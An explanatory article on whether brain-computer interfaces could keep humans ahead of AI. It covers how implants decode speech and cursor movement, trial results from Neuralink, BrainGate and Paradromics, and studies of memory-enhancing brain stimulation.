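# Can brain-computer interfaces keep humans ahead of advanced AI?

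## What is the proposal, and what would "superior to AI" mean?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity for a computer to use, sends signals into the brain, or does both. Implants that record are still experimental medical devices, and most people who have them are paralysed or have lost the ability to speak. But Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, have each presented some merger of human and machine minds as a way for people to keep up with AI.

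### How an interface works

Brain cells called neurons pass signals as brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Recording devices detect traces of this activity, which are clearer when the sensor is closer to the cells. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp and needs no surgery, but the skull blurs the signal. Other methods outside the skull measure the magnetic fields of active neurons or track blood flow with a scanner. Surgeons can also place electrodes on the surface of the brain, thread them into a blood vessel that runs through it, or insert them into the brain tissue.

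Neuralink does the last of these. Its N1 implant has more than 1,000 electrodes on threads thinner than a human hair, according to Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin 'High-Volume' Production of Brain Implants*. Each recording or stimulation site, usually one electrode, is called a channel. *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes the January 2024 surgery on the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed the threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement.

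Electrodes that lie right against neurons get the cleanest signal, but Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* explained in January 2026 that going deeper raises the risk of damage and that scarring degrades the signal over time. Each implant detects only the activity near it, so one for moving a cursor goes into the motor cortex and one for speech goes into the areas that direct speaking.

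Recording neural activity is called *reading*, and changing it by stimulation is called *writing*. In *Brain-computer interfaces*, Wolpaw defined a BCI as a system that measures activity in the central nervous system and converts it into artificial output, a standard definition that covers only reading. Deep-brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease by sending current into structures far below the brain's surface, is a form of writing. Interfaces that both read and write are still a matter for research and development, according to the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) in *AI as IA*. A device that only reads can carry a person's intentions to a machine, but a device would have to write to put knowledge or skill into a brain.

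The decoder is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns the activity recorded by the electrodes into movements, words or commands. *Brain-Computer Interface Technology*, by Peckham, Schalk and colleagues, called this translation the central element of every BCI. In rough outline, training a decoder to move a cursor begins with the user trying to move a hand that no longer responds, while a target on the screen shows where the movement should go. The implant records how often the neurons near each channel fire. The program compares many such recordings with the known targets, learns which patterns go with "left" or "up", and then converts new patterns into cursor movements as they arrive. According to the company's account in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), users stop thinking about the hand within minutes and simply steer. However, the match between pattern and movement drifts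 as electrodes shift and the state of the body changes, so users have to recalibrate the decoder. Such a decoder recovers an intention that the user has already formed.

Engineers compare interfaces by information rate, measured in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Correctly picking one of *N* equally likely items conveys log₂ *N* bits, so a correct pick from a grid of 1,024 squares conveys 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. Someone who makes one correct pick every second transmits 10 bits per second, and slower or wrong picks lower the rate. In 2026, a Neuralink participant reached 11.32 bits per second, equivalent to one correct pick per second from about 2,560 squares.

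Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), which reported the record, warned that the figure is not the speed of the cursor and should not be compared carelessly between laboratories, which set different tasks and score them differently. The rate also does not measure how good a choice is. A chess player who names one of 32 equally likely moves sends five bits, whether the move is good or bad.

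### Restoring a function and exceeding it

In October 2025, surgeons in London gave a man with motor neurone disease the first Neuralink implant in the United Kingdom. The next day he moved a cursor with his thoughts and went home, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. This use of an implant is restoration, because the device stands in for movement lost to illness. Cognitive enhancement, by contrast, means raising memory, attention, learning or reasoning above a person's healthy level. Erler and Müller define enhancement more broadly, to include the body as well as the mind. They count a technology as enhancement if it improves some aspect of functioning beyond the normal or gives someone a capability that ordinary people do not have.

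Cursor control shows why the line between restoring an ability and enhancing it blurs. According to Neuralink's figures, which Tesla Mag collected, able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second. One participant reached 11.32, and the company's post, which the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026) reprinted, put that result above "most able-bodied people". Both sides of the comparison come from Neuralink. If it holds, a device meant to restore a lost ability has let its user outperform the average healthy person at this one task.

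Erler and Müller would count even a slower cursor as partly an enhancement, because the patient regains the ordinary use of a computer by controlling it with thought, which healthy people cannot do. They call such cases therapeutic enhancements. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of the interface start-up Merge Labs, similarly told Core Memory that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum."

Pointing faster is not thinking better, and Erler and Müller also distinguish enhancements from mere tools. A calculator does long multiplication for us without improving our own arithmetic. (They acknowledge a rival view, the extended mind thesis, on which outside aids can be part of a person's mind.) An implant that passed questions to an AI and brought back the answers would raise the same doubt, because its owner would get better results but perhaps not become any better at reasoning.

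### The argument for merging

"The merge" is Silicon Valley's name for the proposed joining of human and machine intelligence into one working mind. In the form that Musk has made familiar, the argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will surpass unaided humans in nearly all cognitive work.
2. The human disadvantage lies largely in slow communication with machines.
3. A fast interface to the brain would remove that disadvantage.
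4. So people with such an interface can stay relevant beside AI, or stay in control of it.

Premise 1 is much older than Neuralink. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdid any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. An intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work is now usually called a superintelligence. In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Good wrote that his imagined machine would be the last invention people need make only if it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Advocates of merging with AI seek safety by changing humans rather than by relying on the machine's docility.

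Musk set out the rest at the World Government Summit in Dubai on 13 February 2017. He said the coming merger of biological and digital intelligence was "mostly about bandwidth", and that output from the brain was the main difficulty (Fortune, 2017). According to TechSpot, he said a person typing on a phone sends about 10 bits per second, while one computer sends another about a trillion, which is a hundred billion times faster. He said a high-bandwidth interface would bring about a symbiosis that "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". These two problems correspond to the two halves of the conclusion.

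Later that year the neuroscientist Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. In *To Keep Up With AI, We'll Need High-Tech Brains*, a Wall Street Journal essay, Koch (2017) called for a "crash program" to develop safe, cheap and durable devices for manipulating brain processes. He doubted that stimulation from outside the skull would be enough, and thought that boosting brain power would require listening to and controlling individual neurons. Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* quotes his hopes, which include learning new skills and facts "without even trying" and linking several brains into a single conscious mind. That October he told a conference in Seattle that studying the brain was very urgent whether AI led to paradise or to nightmare,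 as GeekWire (2017) reported. Koch's proposal depends on writing to the brain far more than Musk's does. It aims to change the brain's own power to learn and think, so his argument depends little on premise 2.

Altman's reason, also from 2017, was political. *The Merge* argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and that it would be better for everyone to be on one team, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, Altman foresaw humans serving as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. He thought the merge had already begun, with phones and social media feeds that shape what people do and feel, and said it could take the form of electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot. Since he counts friendship with a chatbot as a merge, his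 argument does not depend on a fast interface. He still went on to back one as a co-founder of Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors.

By then the idea had a wider following. In early 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint described Musk's plan to increase implant production as part of an effort to let humans keep pace with superintelligent AI. It also said that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence work, wanted to put off having children until such devices could augment their intelligence. In July, Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argued that people would struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world unless humans and machines merged faster. A more hostile article in The Nation (2026) that month set Altman's old essay beside his May statement that OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people", not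 entities to replace them.

Musk restated the case twice in the autumn of 2026. In an interview on 23 September, he put the peak human rate at about 100 bits per second and again put the computer rate at a trillion, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). His emphasis had changed since Dubai. He now said that even a friendly AI that wanted to serve people would find them too slow, and that talking to a human would be for it what talking to a tree is for us. Anything that speeds up human communication would therefore improve alignment, the fit between what people want and what AI does. This version requires people only to make their wishes known quickly enough, not to match the machines.

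On 30 October, Musk predicted in a post that the output of Neuralink's first product would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reprinted the post. NDTV Profit's *Neuralink Working On Technologies That Could Alter How People Perceive And Interact* described this as a long-term ambition, beyond what the company's existing technology does.

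### Four meanings of "superior"

"Superior to AI" can mean keeping pace with AI, staying useful or staying in control, which are different aims. It can also come to mean superior to unenhanced humans, which has little to do with AI. A venture capitalist, for example, once told the Mint columnist that plugging AI into the mind would make its owner the smartest person in the room. But someone who outperforms every other person can still lose to a machine. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion and the best human player alive.

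Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue in their first match a year earlier, in 1996. He was then superior in a stronger sense, *above AI working alone*, meaning that the person gets a better result than the machine does by itself. The person doesn't have to be exceptional. In the 1950s a decent club player could beat any chess program. Being superior in this sense also doesn't give the person power over the machine. Kasparov's win gave him no say in how IBM rebuilt Deep Blue for the rematch.

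Once an implant contains AI, the comparison also depends on whether the AI's work counts as the person's. With a hidden link to Deep Blue, a beginner could have won games against Kasparov without learning any chess. Those wins would show how well the pair plays, and a test of the beginner playing unaided would give a very different result.

What Musk called the usefulness problem concerns *adding something to what AI does*. The measure is the person's marginal contribution, which is how much better the result is with the person than with the AI alone. People can contribute without being the better thinker. Erler and Müller discuss a proposed moral adviser, an AI that would start from its user's stated values and work out what they imply, with a capacity for processing information that no human has. The user would reason less well than the adviser but would still contribute the values it starts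 from. A grandmaster who advises a much stronger chess program, however, may add nothing if every suggestion is worse than the move the program would have played. Contributing also doesn't give a person the right to decide. An employee who corrects an AI system's drafts may improve every one of them while a manager chooses what the system works on and when to switch it off.

That manager has the remaining kind of superiority, *authority over AI*: the power to set its goals, overrule it and stop it. A manager can have authority without being more capable than the system, and even without contributing anything useful, since overruling a good system may make its results worse. Neuralink's engineers built a small example in late October 2026 at the home of a trial participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), who can no longer move or speak. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу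 для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) describes a prototype in which he silently says "Hey, Neuralink" followed by a task, and Musk's AI agent Grok then takes over the computer's operating system and carries the task out. He can give Grok orders without being faster or cleverer than it is. His authority depends on Grok obeying him, and he would keep it over a far more capable Grok for as long as that one obeyed him too.

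## What can brain implants do in people today?

The man who gives Grok instructions is one of a small number of people with this kind of implant. Neuralink reported 21 participants worldwide in late January 2026. BrainGate, a research group of American universities and hospitals, has tested implanted electrodes in paralysed people for well over a decade. Paradromics, a company in Austin, Texas, announced its first long-term implant in a patient in June 2026. All three groups place electrodes inside the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to read its activity and turn it into speech or computer commands.

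### From a neuron to a word

Casey Harrell, a BrainGate participant, is paralysed by ALS, and only people used to his speech can understand it. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how his implant turns an attempt to speak into a sentence. In 2023 surgeons placed four silicon chips, each with 64 needle-like electrodes 1.5 millimetres long, in the part of his motor cortex that directs speech. When he tries to say a word, neurons there fire, and each firing, or spike, briefly changes the voltage at nearby electrodes.

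The recording equipment measures the voltage at every electrode 30,000 times a second. Software filters out the slow waves and subtracts the noise common to all the electrodes on a chip. It counts a spike each time the voltage dips past a threshold, set at 4.5 times the electrode's typical fluctuation. It also measures the signal's power in the range of frequencies that spikes occupy, which picks up firing too faint to cross the threshold. The decoder receives both measures from each of 256 electrodes, a total of 512 numbers, every 20 milliseconds.

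Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these numbers to estimate how likely it is that Harrell is attempting each of the 39 sounds of American English, or no sound. A language model then searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits both the sounds and the usual patterns of English. The words appear on a screen one by one, and a synthetic voice trained to match his voice before ALS can read the finished sentence aloud. Two more decoders use signals from the same electrodes to let him control a computer. One converts imagined movements of his right hand into the direction and speed of a cursor, and the other converts an imagined squeeze into a click.

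The speech decoder works from attempted mouth movements, so Harrell has to try to speak. At first he voiced the words as well as he could. Later he only mouthed them, which took less effort, and his speed rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50.

A brain implant records far more data than its user's choices convey. Neuralink's N1 collects about 200 million bits per second from its electrodes and can send about one million bits per second over Bluetooth, according to company figures in *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, an explainer on the enthusiast site ElonX. Someone steering a cursor with it transmits about 10 bits per second.

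### Steering a cursor

Laboratories score cursor control with a grid of squares. The screen marks one square, the user moves the cursor there and selects it, and the screen marks another at random. The score is:

rate = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ time in seconds

*N* is the number of squares. The formula treats the grid as an on-screen keyboard with one delete key, which leaves *N* − 1 keys for typing. Wrong selections lower the rate because each one would take a press of the delete key to undo. If wrong selections outnumber correct ones, the rate is zero.

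Neuralink's version of the task, Webgrid, has 30 rows of 30 squares, so *N* is 900 and each correct selection counts for log₂ 899, or about 9.8 bits. One correct selection per second gives 9.8 bits per second. A user who made 54 correct selections and 6 wrong ones in a minute would score 9.8 × (54 − 6) ÷ 60, or about 7.8 bits per second, a fifth less than if all 60 had been correct.

Harrell's score depended on the grid. With his implant, he reached 2.90 bits per second on a grid of 14 by 14 squares and 1.67 on one of 6 by 6, where the squares are easier to hit but each is worth fewer bits. Card and colleagues also had him select squares by looking at them while a camera tracked his eyes. This way, he scored 0.80 bits per second on the 14 by 14 grid and 2.59 on the 6 by 6 grid. Eye tracking, which needs no surgery, therefore outperformed his implant for large buttons. He usually chose to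 use his gaze for the system's own menus and the neural cursor for his computer.

Scores have risen considerably in a decade. In 2017, the three participants in the BrainGate study *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* scored between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, scored 4.6 in his first research session and had reached 8.0 by May 2024, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). The company's engineers scored about 10 with a mouse.

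By January 2026, Neuralink was reporting that several participants had reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the range of an average mouse user, and that one, Nick Wray, had passed 10 in his first week. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a table compiled from public announcements, lists personal records for six of the first 19 participants: 4.93, 5.5, 7, 9.51, 10.08 and 10.39. Three of the six are below the mouse range. These records, like the 11.32 that a participant reached later in 2026, are higher than the rate someone keeps up through a day's work.

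Even the lower speeds are enough to run a computer. Sebastian, a 23-year-old medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day to study and annotate papers, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which relayed Neuralink's January figures. Arbaugh has gone back to university to study neuroscience. Wray has used his cursor control to direct a robotic arm and feed himself.

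### Typing and speaking

People can type faster when an implant decodes their attempted finger movements than when they pick letters one at a time with a neural cursor. In the BrainGate study *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), two paralysed people attempted the finger movements of typing on a standard keyboard. The decoder needed as few as 30 practice sentences. The faster participant reached 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute, with 1.6% of the words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Neuralink's participants have typed at up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements.

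Speech decoding has gone further. In 2023 Pat Bennett, a woman with ALS, reached 62 words per minute in a Stanford study, according to Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*. That was about twice Harrell's initial speed, but the decoder got nearly a quarter of her words wrong. Harrell's decoder was about 90% accurate with the full vocabulary on his second day of use. It then held 97.5% accuracy for more than eight months, at around 32 words per minute, according to Impact Lab's *Breakthrough in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024).

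His later record is the best evidence of what an implant can do outside a laboratory. For the first nine months, a researcher had to come and set up the equipment. After that, his carers did it in about 20 minutes a day, and he used the system on 364 of the next 397 days. Over nearly two years, he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 per minute. He also held a full-time job. Before the implant, he communicated through an interpreter who could follow his speech or by typing with a head-controlled mouse, both at under 7 words per minute.

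The system's accuracy depends on how Harrell uses it. When Card and colleagues asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right if he voiced them, at about 31 words per minute, and 96.5% if he mouthed them, at about 50. It was less accurate in conversation, where Harrell rated 53% of his sentences as entirely correct. He corrected another 13% on the screen and rated 26% as mostly correct, including one that read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". About 8% were wrong. The ratings are strict, since a missing plural was enough to keep a sentence from being rated entirely correct, and he often ran several sentences together, which gave the decoder more chances to make a mistake.

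Neuralink published a faster result on 28 October 2026. One participant in VOICE, its trial for people who have lost their speech, reached 75 words per minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and 5.8% of the words were wrong. El Español, which reported the figures, called them preliminary. The result is somewhat faster than Bennett's and much more accurate. It is less accurate than Harrell's slower mouthed speech, and it isn't backed by anything like his two years of daily use.

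The prototype that let a participant use Grok came out of the same trial. According to Tesla Mag's account of a company post, Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at his home and built eight new functions with him. None of the engineers has an implant, so they relied on him to judge the designs. One function detects when he is trying to speak, so he doesn't have to press a button first. Another sends his synthetic voice directly into a phone call, and he and his wife were soon joking on the phone again.

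Neuralink presented the Grok agent as a first illustration of what a faster link between brain and machine would allow, but its post gave no speed or accuracy figures for any of the eight. One imagined sentence can prompt Grok to make a long series of clicks, but the sentence itself reaches the computer no faster than before.

### The benchmark above 200 bits per second

Paradromics advertises a rate of more than 200 bits per second for its Connexus implant, based on tests in sheep. The company says this is 10 to 20 times the rate BrainGate and Neuralink have shown in their trials. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 201.9 bits per second in one sheep and 230.1 in another, nine to ten months after surgery.

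The researchers played the sheep rapid sequences of pure tones while the implant recorded from 421 channels in the auditory cortex, the area that processes sound. They then used a neural network to predict from the recordings which tone had just been played. The score is the mutual information between the tones and the predictions, which measures how much a prediction reduces uncertainty about which tone was played. Information rates were highest with tones of about 10 milliseconds. If tones of that length are played without gaps, there are 100 per second, so 200 bits per second is two bits per tone, enough to tell four equally likely tones apart without error.

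The researchers supplied all the information by playing sounds to the sheep, then measured how much of it they could recover. The sheep didn't have to choose or communicate anything. *SONIC*, the preprint that introduced the method, treats the brain and the implant together as a noisy communication channel. Sound gives the auditory cortex a steady supply of information, so the method is a good test of the hardware. A person moving a cursor has to see the target, decide on a movement and attempt it before there is anything to read. The Neuralink comparison is therefore between what one device can pick up from a busy sensory area and what a person can do with another device.

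It suggests that electrodes need not limit users to 10 bits per second, at least if the motor cortex proves as readable as a sheep's auditory cortex. Whether a healthy person could use a faster link is a separate question. The company estimates that ordinary speech, when transcribed, carries only about 40 bits per second.

The benchmark also accounts for delay, which the usual scores leave out. Paradromics' *Think Fast* points out that a decoder can look fast by recording a long stretch of brain activity and decoding it afterwards, which is useless in a conversation. Connexus reached its 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and more than 100 with a delay of 11. In the company's demonstration with a Super Mario game, a delay of 200 milliseconds made the game clumsy, and 500 made it unplayable.

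The first long-term test of Connexus in a person has only just begun. Paradromics (2026) announced on 17 June that surgeons at the University of Michigan had implanted the device in a woman who has difficulty speaking because of motor neurone disease. Researchers will follow her for six years to test whether the implant is safe, can restore her speech and lets her control a computer.

### Wear, surgery and approval

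Arbaugh's implant began to fail within weeks of his surgery. Some of its threads pulled out of the brain, and his peak score fell from about 8 bits per second to 2. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reported that around 870 of the 1,024 electrodes had stopped working. Arbaugh asked whether surgeons could remove, fix or replace the implant, but Neuralink's medical team preferred to avoid another operation. Engineers instead rewrote the software to make better use of the combined activity around the remaining electrodes. His score recovered, and 133 days after the surgery he reached 9.51 bits per second with about 15% of the electrodes working, so performance does not necessarily fall in proportion to the number of electrodes lost.

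For the second participant, the surgical team reduced brain movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* reported no thread retraction, but only about 400 of his electrodes were giving a signal (39%, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*). A thread can stay in place and still have electrodes that pick up nothing useful. Neuralink has since said that the signal improved in 18 of the 20 participants who followed Arbaugh, and it is still working on better ways to hold the threads in place.

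Harrell's rigid electrodes have been steadier. More than 90% of those on each chip could detect spikes throughout the first 19 months, and the pattern of activity that went with speech changed slowly enough for the decoder to adjust in the background. But the system is bulky. Wires run from the chips to sockets fixed to his skull, and from there to a cart of four computers, so he cannot use it away from home. Neuralink and Paradromics have avoided this with wireless implants that sit entirely under the skin.

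Some implants have lasted much longer. In 2015 surgeons in the Netherlands placed electrodes on the surface of the brain of a woman with ALS, and for more than three years the device was her only way to communicate. She stopped using it at home in 2023. Impact Lab reported that her doctors found no technical fault, but scans showed that her brain was wasting away, and they concluded that the disease had probably left it unable to produce a reliable signal. Paradromics says that an earlier research version of its electrodes has recorded steadily in sheep for over four years. The oldest Neuralink implant in a person dates from January 2024, so nobody yet knows how one will perform after ten years.

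All of these devices require surgeons to open the skull. In a 2017 paper, BrainGate researchers listed bleeding, infection, seizures and headache among the immediate risks. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse effects from its device, but that claim is based on its own reporting and about twenty people. Many paralysed people would accept the risk. In one survey cited in the BrainGate paper, more than half of respondents with spinal cord injuries said they would definitely or very likely have surgery for such an implant.

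Regulators have so far allowed these three systems only in research. As of 30 October 2026, no health authority had approved a Neuralink device, according to Tesla Mag. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given Neuralink "breakthrough" status for speech and for Blindsight, its planned vision implant. This status speeds up review but does not guarantee approval. BrainGate and Paradromics are being tested under investigational device exemptions, which permit tests of unapproved devices in people. Paradromics calls its trial "FDA-approved", which means that the FDA has approved the study but not the implant itself.

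### Measured against healthy people

The 2017 BrainGate paper collected typical speeds for people without paralysis. Beside them, and the mouse scores that Neuralink uses, the implants look like this:

| Task | With an implant | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting squares on a grid | Personal bests from 4.9 to 11.3 bits per second (Neuralink) | 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse |
| Typing | 22 words per minute (BrainGate), up to 40 (Neuralink) | 12 to 19 on a smartphone, 40 to 60 for touch typists |
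| Speaking | 56 words per minute (Harrell at home), 75 (Neuralink's best) | 90 to 170 |

Neuralink's fastest users type faster than people do on a phone and about as fast as the slowest touch typists. Even the fastest speech through an implant is slower than a slow talker's. On the grid test, a few users have beaten the average score for a mouse, but skilled mouse users score higher still. Bliss Chapman, a former Neuralink employee, holds the company's record with a mouse, 17.1 bits per second on a 35-by-35 grid, or about five correct selections every three seconds.

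Every participant in these trials had lost movement or speech. For someone like Harrell, the useful comparison is with the 6 or 7 words per minute he could manage before his implant. None of the trials aimed to improve memory or attention, though other devices have been tested for this. Neuralink's stated goal for speech is 140 words per minute, an ordinary conversational pace. Musk predicts that its users will go far beyond that, but the company has not said when or by how much.

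Neuralink hopes to put an implant in a healthy person by 2030, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025). Based on today's results, brain surgery would give that person cursor control about as good as a mouse and a synthetic voice slower than their own.

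## Has any device made a person think better?

The implants described so far carry out words and movements that their users have already planned. To improve memory or attention, a device has to change the brain's own activity, and most of those that researchers have tested do this with electrical pulses. Several have raised scores on memory tests by about 10% to 50%. But almost everyone who took those tests had epilepsy, and in the larger studies, people whose memory was already good gained the least. No study has yet shown that a device makes healthy people better at thinking in general.

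Most participants in this research are epilepsy patients. When drugs fail to control someone's seizures, surgeons may place electrodes in the brain for a week or more to find where the seizures begin. Researchers can use the same electrodes for memory experiments while the patient waits in hospital, so nobody needs brain surgery just for an experiment.

### Stimulating at the right moment

Whether people remember a word depends partly on the state of their brain when they first see it, during the stage called encoding. A closed-loop device records brain activity, estimates how well encoding is going and stimulates the brain only when it is going badly. An open-loop device stimulates the brain regardless of its activity.

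Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, tried the closed-loop approach on 25 epilepsy patients. In at least three sessions, the electrodes only recorded. Each patient saw 12 nouns one after another, did arithmetic as a distraction, and then said aloud as many nouns as they could remember. For every noun, the researchers measured the strength of brain activity at each electrode, at frequencies from 3 to 180 cycles per second.

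They used these measurements to build a separate model for each patient. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability that the patient will recall the word:

probability of recall = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and higher scores give higher probabilities. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best separate the words the patient later recalled from those they forgot. Across patients, strong fast activity and weak slow activity tended to predict recall.

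In later sessions, the model ran while the patient studied new lists. On some lists, the system sent half a second of current between two neighbouring electrodes whenever the probability fell below 0.5. On the others, the model still made predictions but the system sent no current. The researchers could compare words studied with stimulation to words studied without it that had also looked likely to be forgotten.

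The model predicted recall poorly. Given one word that a patient later recalled and one that they forgot, it would rate the recalled word higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, made patients 15% more likely to recall a word. These patients had recalled about 26% of the words in the recording sessions, so a 15% increase is roughly four percentage points, or half an extra word on a list of 12 if it applied to every word. The statistical evidence was modest (*p* = 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the method). In patients whose electrodes were elsewhere, recall fell slightly with stimulation, but this could easily have been chance. Patients were tested straight after the arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have remembered more the next day.

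A larger analysis supports the idea that timing matters. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues, 2026) covers 61 sessions of the same kind of word test with 50 epilepsy patients, all stimulated in the left lateral temporal cortex. In 39 sessions, the system stimulated the brain when it predicted a lapse, and recall was 12.4% better than on unstimulated lists. In the other 22, it stimulated at random moments, and recall changed by less than 1%.

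Improvement with closed-loop stimulation varied widely between patients. Those who normally recalled less than 30% of the words improved by 21.5%, while the rest improved by only 2.8%, too little to distinguish from no effect. Chance could produce some of this pattern, because a person who happens to do badly on the unstimulated lists will tend to do better on the stimulated ones. But patients who received random stimulation did not show this pattern, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

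The model learns from a patient's own successes and failures, and the stimulation is meant to make bad moments more like good ones. Someone who performs fairly well even at their worst probably has less to gain, and the method isn't designed to lift anyone above their own best.

Better electrode placement might still increase the benefit. In *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects*, a closed-loop study of 47 patients, stimulation helped when the target lay near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. Zhang and colleagues likewise found larger gains at sites with strong connections to the regions people use to learn words. Some of their patients did worse with stimulation than without it, and electrode location may be part of the reason.

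### The hippocampal prosthesis

A second line of research tries to supply the brain with a particular pattern of activity, not just a well-timed pulse. It targets the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is essential for forming memories of events. In the 1950s surgeons removed the hippocampus of a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. *From Alzheimer's to PTSD* (Ballon, 2026) recounts that H.M. could still remember the distant past but could not retain anything new.

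Within the hippocampus, signals pass from area CA3 to area CA1. Dong Song and Theodore Berger, at the University of Southern California, built a mathematical model that predicts the firing of CA1 neurons from activity in CA3. They fit it to recordings made while a patient successfully memorizes pictures. The prosthesis then records activity in CA3, calculates the CA1 pattern that should follow, and delivers that pattern to CA1 as tiny electrical pulses. Song compares this to repairing a broken bridge.

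*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) reported the first human results. According to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), eight epilepsy patients took part. In one test, they saw a simple image, waited briefly while the screen was blank, and then picked the image out of four or five. Stimulation improved their scores by 37% over baseline. In another, they had to recognise distinctive photographs up to 75 minutes after seeing them, and their scores improved by 35%.

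A follow-up with 25 patients separated those with memory problems from those without. In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022) stimulated the hippocampus for four seconds as each picture appeared. They gave no stimulation during the recognition test, which again covered up to 75 minutes. For comparison, some pictures came with no stimulation and others with a wrong pattern, either a random one or one from a different type of picture.

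| Patients | No stimulation | Matching pattern | Wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired memory (12) | 61.9% correct | 75.5% | 56.4% |
| Normal memory (12) | 76.1% correct | 83.0% | 75.9% |

The last column shows that current alone did not produce the gains. The normal group's improvement of about seven percentage points is the closest this research comes to an enhancement. Scores in that group had a standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread for test scores, of about 15 points, so the gain was a little under half an SD. However, the gain was on one test of picture recognition, and everyone in the group had epilepsy. The four people in the group with a history of serious head injury did not improve.

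The team's handling of its data is also a reason for caution. One version of the model used a separate stimulation pattern for each category of picture, and the pattern for buildings consistently made memory worse. Roeder and colleagues left the building trials out of the analysis, arguing that the category was badly defined because it ranged from houses to bridges. They may have been right about the category, but leaving out trials in which stimulation did harm makes the average effect look better.

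The team's next paper, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024), included those trials. It tested the category patterns in 14 patients, with the aim of strengthening memory for specific content. The team analyzed each patient's memory for animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles separately, which gave 67 combinations of patient and category with enough data. Stimulation with the matching pattern significantly improved memory in nine combinations and worsened it in five. With the wrong category's pattern, memory improved in seven and worsened in nine. Nearly all the gains from matching patterns were in people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. None of the four people with intact memory who were stimulated on both sides improved in any category.

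These results could both miss real effects and include false ones. A patient typically saw only six or seven pictures per category with the matching pattern, and the researchers estimated the study's statistical power at about 10%, so it would miss a real effect about nine times out of ten. With 67 comparisons, a few could also easily look like successes by chance.

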